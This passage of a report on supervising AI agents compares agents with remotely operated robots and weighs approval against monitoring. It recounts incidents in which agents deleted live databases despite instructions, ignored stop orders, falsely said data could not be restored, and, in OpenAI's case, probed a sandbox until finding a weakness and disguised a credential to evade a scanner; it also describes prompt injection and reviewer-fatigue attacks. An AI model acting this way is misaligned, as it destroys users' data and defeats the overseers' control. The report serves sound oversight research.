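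Users mostly interrupted the agent to improve its work. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. A rising interruption rate is therefore poor evidence that users are catching dangerous actions.

Anthropic also classified 998,481 tool calls from other companies' agents that use its models. Some form of human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, where a mistake may be hardest to spot. A model made these classifications, and manual checks showed that it sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower.

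### A code freeze that nothing enforced

The usage data cover ordinary work, in which most actions are harmless. The main evidence of what happens when an agent ignores a limit is accounts by the people affected. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

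Lemkin had imposed the freeze by telling the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters and says that Replit's design offered no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr had also assumed that its test and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one. The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries had returned nothing.

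The instruction had no effect, and the agent could delete live data without approval. SaaStr's account mentions no attempt to stop the deletion while it was happening. Afterwards the agent wrote that nobody could restore the data, but SaaStr recovered it. Anyone who relies on an agent's own report after such an incident may therefore give up on a recovery that would work.

Dhaka Stream reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and acknowledged the problem with the freeze. The company then separated test databases from live ones and announced a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Replit now describes a stronger measure, in which the agent reads live data through a read-only copy and cannot delete anything through it, even if it ignores an instruction.

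### An inbox and three orders to stop

Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, lost control of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in February 2026. She had asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. It started deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation and a screenshot of the conversation.

The screenshot shows Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01, to stop at 6:02, and again, in capitals, to stop at 6:03. The agent kept running commands. Yue could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

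Yue believes that compaction removed her instruction to wait. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so software for long tasks periodically replaces older text with a shorter summary. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. If the summary left out the instruction, the model no longer had it.

This explanation is plausible, though nobody has confirmed it. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* notes that neither the session logs nor an analysis by OpenClaw's developers is public. A later exchange seems to contradict the explanation. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes and admitted violating it. But her question repeated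 the instruction, so the model could have given that answer even if the earlier text was gone.

The stop command failed for a separate reason. Yue's messages appeared in the conversation, so a broken connection does not explain why they had no effect. In a test release numbered for 24 February, OpenClaw's developers added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. This suggests the earlier version had passed two of her orders to the model as ordinary conversation. The new version still requires a stop phrase to be the whole message, which a frightened user may not remember. A stop button that acts directly on the program would avoid this problem.

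### An internal model that got around its restrictions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures by a model the company designed to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, staff told the model to post the results of one test in the company's Slack workspace and nowhere else. The test's public instructions asked participants to submit results on the website GitHub, and the model followed those instead.

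A sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, should have prevented the upload. Earlier models had stopped trying when it blocked them, but this model kept trying for about an hour until it found a weakness, and then published the results. Both the staff's instruction and the technical restriction therefore failed.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a security scanner blocked one attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not recognise it. It stated in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was getting around the scanner. OpenAI concludes that each action in a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome.

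A serious difficulty for staged authorisation is that a person who approves one tool call at a time could agree to every step without seeing where the steps lead. Plans may be easier to judge than single calls, but the same difficulty returns if the agent departs from its plan after approval.

OpenAI's own intervention did take effect. The company paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. In a replay of a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company published no counts, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was.

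### A deletion in nine seconds

The post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a company's live database and all its volume-level backups with one request to the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for any stop command.

When asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. The model generated this list afterwards, so it is not a record of why the agent acted, although the company calls it a confession. If the rules were in the agent's instructions at the time, the instructions failed to stop it. A person could have intervened only before the agent sent the request. The company could also have kept at least one backup that the agent could not access.

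| Incident | Instruction | Approval | Stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Repeated but not followed | Required only in words | None reported |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Possibly lost in compaction | Required only in words | Ignored in the chat; worked at the computer |
| OpenAI's upload to GitHub | Overridden by conflicting instructions | None reported | OpenAI later paused access |
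| Cursor | Apparently not followed | None reported | No time to use one |

None of these accounts describes a person who approved the harmful action without reading it. Such cases may well exist, but people who clicked "approve" have less reason to publicise them.

### No count of the runs that went well

These accounts are as selective as the reports from Fukushima, because users mostly describe runs that went badly and companies choose which of their failures to disclose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* collects the reports of Yue's case under a cautious title, in which the agent "reportedly" tried to delete her emails.

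Anthropic's sample of tool calls gives some idea of what the reports omit. Of the 998,481 calls, about 0.8 per cent (roughly 8,000) appeared irreversible, for example because they sent an email to a customer. Nearly all of these may have been what the user wanted, but the sample was not designed to measure this. It also covers only one company's models, and almost half the calls were for software engineering.

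Near misses are even harder to count. Anthropic describes three that its classifier stopped inside the company. In one, an agent tried to end processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. These examples show that the classifier can prevent real damage, but Anthropic chose them for an article promoting the feature. A useful record would include every block over a fixed period, how many were mistaken, and the total number of runs.

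### Four ways of losing supervision

People can lose oversight of an agent when the connection breaks, the supervisor is absent, an instruction is lost or someone approves a request without reading it. These failures leave different signs, so a safeguard against one may not work against another.

For an AI agent, the closest equivalent of a robot's link loss is a broken connection to the user. The agent may keep working, because the user's phone and the agent's tools often have separate connections. According to CoClaw, an OpenClaw session can continue after the user's app disconnects. None of the four incidents began with a broken connection.

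When the user is away, the connection still works but the agent's requests go unanswered. The absence is sometimes deliberate. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers review the results in the morning. Without a heartbeat signal like the robots', software waiting for a reply cannot distinguish an absent user from a broken connection.

When an instruction is dropped, the connection still works and the person may be watching, but the model no longer has the rule it should follow. Yue's case is probably an example. OpenAI found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, which suggests that the problem is not limited to compaction. The user gets no warning until the agent does something forbidden. Developers can reduce the risk by putting the rule in the program that carries out the tool calls, where compaction cannot remove it.

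Approvals given without reading the request are the hardest failure to detect from the records, because every action has a recorded approval. Timeouts and connection checks would not detect them either. Anthropic found the problem by planting a prompt that people should have refused, and companies could occasionally test their own staff the same way.

The OpenAI model that disguised a credential fits none of these descriptions. The scanner had blocked it, and it wrote in its reasoning that it was getting around the block. Restoring a connection, finding the user or repeating the instruction might not have stopped it. Supervision in such a case depends on restrictions the agent cannot get past and on someone who notices when it tries.

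## Which lessons from robots carry over to AI agents

The robot evidence suggests five rules: silence should mean no, a safe state should exist before work starts, people should approve whole steps, authority should have limits and an expiry time, and designers should expect operators to make mistakes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) builds on a definition of autonomy from robotics. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) places their levels in a tradition that began with Sheridan and Verplank's scale for undersea manipulators. These comparisons concern how much a machine does alone, not what it should do when nobody answers. Applying the five rules to AI agents is this report's inference, except where a named source makes the comparison.

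### How agents differ from robots

A waiting robot drains its battery and may absorb radiation, whereas a program can save a paused agent's state for days using very few resources. But the systems the agent was changing do not pause with it. Customers may keep placing orders while half of their records are in a new database, so the pause can still damage the business.

Agents can also produce far more approval requests than the pipe robot, which needed five approvals for a whole job. In its guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) calls continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them.

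A robot's timeout can detect a dead link within seconds, but not a person who approves everything without reading. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very short response times may indicate rubber-stamping. These patterns emerge only over many approvals, so tracking them will not stop a single careless approval from taking effect.

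The most serious difference is that an agent may be able to interfere with its own supervision. A fixed robot controller has no command for disabling its timer, but a general-purpose agent can reinterpret its task and, if its permissions allow, change the programs that supervise it. The OpenAI model did something close to this when it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. The problem comes from the software, so a robot run by a general-purpose model could have it too.

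### Silence should mean no

If silence counted as approval, the pipe robot could start its blade after losing its connection, and an agent could delete files while its user slept. IMDA recommends denying actions by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar principle behind the major agent platforms, under which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

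Refusing by default can cause harm. Suppose a security agent finds an intruder copying customer data and asks for permission to lock the stolen account. If nobody answers, the copying continues. The company can avoid this by authorising the lock beforehand, just as a site can let a robot retreat from rising radiation without asking. The agent then acts on earlier permission and doesn't treat silence as consent. Refusing by default carries over well to AI agents when protective actions are approved in advance. It also causes fewer problems than it does for robots, because a waiting agent rarely needs rescuing.

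### When a machine gains by asking

An agent might still calculate that it would do better to act without waiting. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a machine has a reason to wait. The robot in the paper, which stands for any AI system, tries to do what a human wants but is unsure how much the human would value a proposed action.

The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. Switching off is worth 0, and the action is worth *U*, which the human knows and the robot does not. A human who always chooses correctly allows the action only when it does no harm, so the robot's gain from waiting is

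Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where E stands for the expected value. The gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

In an invented example, an agent estimates that a deletion has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Acting alone is worth 4 on average. Asking a human first is worth 9, because the human blocks the bad deletion, so the agent gains 5 by asking. If the agent were certain that the deletion was good, it would gain nothing by asking.

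Human mistakes reduce the gain from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. In the deletion example, the gain falls from 5 to 0.68 if the approver refuses only 13.6 per cent of bad deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. If the approver also refuses 8 per cent of good deletions, the agent does slightly better by not asking.

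For a robot whose belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's choices closely follow the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the overrides were random.

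More uncertainty makes a machine more willing to defer, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explains that a robot with too much uncertainty has a strong incentive to wait and becomes too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Even then, uncertainty may not be enough in that model.

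In the basic off-switch game, the human always replies and waiting carries no penalty, so the game does not cover a human who cannot answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting loses its advantage if a random event replaces the human's decision. A dead link is such an event, since it gives no information about whether the agent's proposed deletion is good.

This report extends the example by supposing that a reply arrives with probability *p*. If silence means no, waiting is worth 9*p*, so an agent that only maximised this score would act alone whenever *p* was below 44 per cent. If silence means yes, waiting is worth 4 + 5*p*. The agent then never loses by asking, but when *p* is zero it goes ahead with every deletion, good or bad. This suggests that designers cannot rely on an agent's uncertainty to make it wait during an outage, and that the program carrying out its tool calls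 has to block them.

### A safe state before work starts

Before it starts the blade, the pipe robot should check that it can stop safely at any point. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, stopping also gave one robot's operator time to prevent a fall. For an AI agent, stopping safely means leaving the systems it is changing in a working state.

Human approval does not make an action reversible. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as depending on the action and how hard it is to undo in practice, regardless of who authorised it. IMDA notes that changes may be hard to reverse once they trigger obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

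Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a general-purpose agent might take, so nobody can prepare a safe state for each one. A database owner can still require a backup and a tested way to undo any change before a person or an agent makes it. The lesson carries over to agents that change live systems, but matters much less for agents that only read documents.

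### A database migration that loses its approver

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's million customers to a new database in 100 batches of 10,000. Once a batch has moved, the shop uses the new database for those customers. An employee has approved the whole move, but not the deletion of the old database afterwards. After 60 batches, the employee's connection fails. Customers in the new database have already placed 2,000 new orders.

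| Choice | Result | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 600,000 customers are in the new database and 400,000 in the old one | If every program can find customers in both |
| Roll back | All customers return to the old database | If a tested procedure also copies back the 2,000 new orders |
| Finish the approved step | The other 400,000 customers move, and the old database stays as a copy | If every batch passes an automatic check |
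| Continue | The agent also deletes the old database | Never, because nobody approved the deletion |

Stopping may not be the safest choice, even though the agent itself can wait indefinitely. If a billing program runs at midnight and reads only the old database, it will miss 600,000 customers. The pause then has a deadline, much as a battery limits how long a robot can wait.

Rolling back can also cause damage. If the agent restored the backup it made before the move, the 2,000 orders would disappear. A reverse procedure could keep the orders, but it could not recall confirmation emails the shop had already sent.

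Finishing the move is probably the best choice if each batch passes a check that compares the old and new records. Without that check, an error in converting addresses could spread to another 400,000 customers. If a batch fails, the agent should stop. If nobody returns in time, it should reverse the move before midnight. The employee would have to approve that reversal in advance, along with the move.

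A better plan would avoid the choice. The agent could copy every customer's record to the new database while the shop kept using the old one, keep the copy up to date, and then switch the whole shop over at once. If the employee became unreachable during the copying, the shop would still work from the old database, and after the switch it would work from the new one.

### Approve whole steps, not single movements

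Approving a few whole steps instead of many small commands saved most of the pipe robot's waiting time. With agents, it can also save the approver's attention. IMDA adapts the levels of Feng and colleagues to describe one arrangement where the agent needs approval before significant steps, such as writing to a database, and another where it needs approval only before critical steps, such as deleting one. If every batch in the migration counted as a separate write, the first arrangement would produce 100 requests and the second only one.

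Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated where to place checks in an agent's task so that the whole task, including any repairs, would take the least time. In their experiment, 48 people monitored agents and corrected the agents' mistakes, with checks either during the task or only at the end. Checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them. The experiment did not include approval of every action, so it is more direct evidence for adding checks to a long task than for removing them from a heavily supervised one.

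The main objection to approving whole steps is that the agent may depart from what the person had in mind. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check invoices and send only the totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into the report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, but sending it would break the user's instruction to send only the totals.

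They had 80 unpaid volunteers judge such requests in four different displays. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| Information in the display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact details, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
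| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of organising that information around the consequence is uncertain, because the estimated difference ranged from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two displays.

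Approving whole steps therefore carries over only in part. An operator can usually see on camera whether a pipe has come away, but cannot tell from a file name where the file's data came from. An approval for an agent should state the permitted result and any forbidden ones, and a separate program should check the result before it leaves the company. Hossain and colleagues built such a monitor, which traced the origin of each file and detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in their tests.

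### Set the limits of authority before contact fails

In the Subterranean Challenge, CERBERUS's supervisor set an area and a time limit before a robot went out of range. IMDA similarly recommends that an AI agent's permissions cover only what the task needs, apply for a limited time or a single session, and not pass to another agent.

One of the framework's case studies is a payroll agent built by the Hong Kong company Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that names the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't permit. The limits still apply if the director becomes unreachable, and the agent cannot use persuasion to get around them.

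Expiry is harder to get right. If the migration agent's permission ran out after batch 60, the time limit would create the half-finished state it is meant to prevent. When permission expires, the agent should be blocked from starting a new step but keep enough access, under separate narrow limits, to finish or reverse the current one.

The invoice example shows another weakness, which is that limits on tools and recipients cannot rule out every harmful combination of permitted actions. This lesson still carries over better than the other four, because a company can set exactly which accounts and files an agent's credentials will open. A robot out of contact may meet an obstacle that has moved, and a time limit cannot remove it.

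### Design for operator error

Even practised operators made major errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals. People who approve agents' actions have less preparation and may face many more decisions. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to agents, and argue that prolonged use weakens the skills that oversight requires. Their paper is a position paper and takes some of its evidence from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, so it remains uncertain how quickly those skills decline in people who supervise agents.

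They recommend training people to recognise fatigue, rotating reviewers, and adding deliberate pauses at important points. IMDA suggests that reviewers justify their decisions in writing before approving or rejecting high-risk actions. These measures could backfire if companies applied them to every request, because reviewers would soon write the same sentence each time.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A program that turned ten quick approvals into a permanent permission would repeat a mistake made by the office assistant Friday, which generalised too far from a few of its user's past answers.

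An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who became less reliable after 25 requests. The attacker hid one malicious action among harmless ones. When the software sent 88 per cent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40 per cent chance of approval. When it sent only 26 per cent, the attack did not succeed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Because the reviewer was a formula rather than a person, these figures only illustrate the risk.

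This lesson applies even more strongly to agents than to robots, but the remedy differs. A robot operator often needs a better view and more time, while someone approving an agent's actions may mainly need fewer requests.

### Approval before each action or monitoring with power to intervene

Feng and colleagues name their five levels of autonomy after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Much of the dispute about supervising agents is over whether the user should be an approver or an observer. An approver signs off consequential actions before they happen, while an observer watches the agent and can only press an emergency off switch. Many real monitoring systems, however, also let people pause or redirect the agent.

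Approval has a clear advantage over monitoring when an action is too fast to interrupt, like the Cursor agent's deletion. Monitoring also relies on people to look at the right moment. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, six of eight participants said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control.

Supporters of monitoring reply that people cannot give every action proper attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft argued in a US government consultation that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. Feng and colleagues add that involving people can introduce errors when the information is too complex for them to understand.

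Turan's simulation also supports selective review. A reviewer who could reliably handle 25 requests let through 57 per cent of the dangerous actions when sent all 125 test actions, and 42 per cent when sent only 64 per cent of the test actions. Turan acknowledges that the direction of the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. Either failure rate would be unacceptable for a live database.

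Both sides need a way to identify the actions that matter, and Feng and colleagues warn that agents may not identify them reliably. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The most permissive reviewer labelled 87 actions safe, and the most cautious labelled only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more often, but a company still has to choose whose judgement to build into the software.

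Isolating an agent can reduce the number of decisions a human has to make. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code run commands freely inside a sandbox removed 84 per cent of its permission prompts. This works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. The OpenAI model that found a weakness in its sandbox shows the danger of relying on one barrier.

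Some companies combine the two approaches. IMDA describes how Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by the severity of a mistake, whether staff could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. An agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer must approve it. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that the arrangement is workable but not how safe it is.

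The choice between requiring approval and monitoring should depend mainly on whether somebody can intervene before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a monitor takes 30 seconds to raise an alarm and a person takes five minutes to respond. That person can restore a deleted file that stays in a recycle bin for 30 days, but can't stop a payment that leaves at once. Approval is therefore the better safeguard for the payment, and monitoring is better for the file.

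A company can also make more actions suitable for monitoring by delaying them. For example, it could hold every outgoing payment for an hour so that a supervisor has time to cancel it. But this is approval unless vetoed, and it has the same weakness as the pipe robot's countdown. If the supervisor loses contact, the payment system should keep holding the money after the hour ends.
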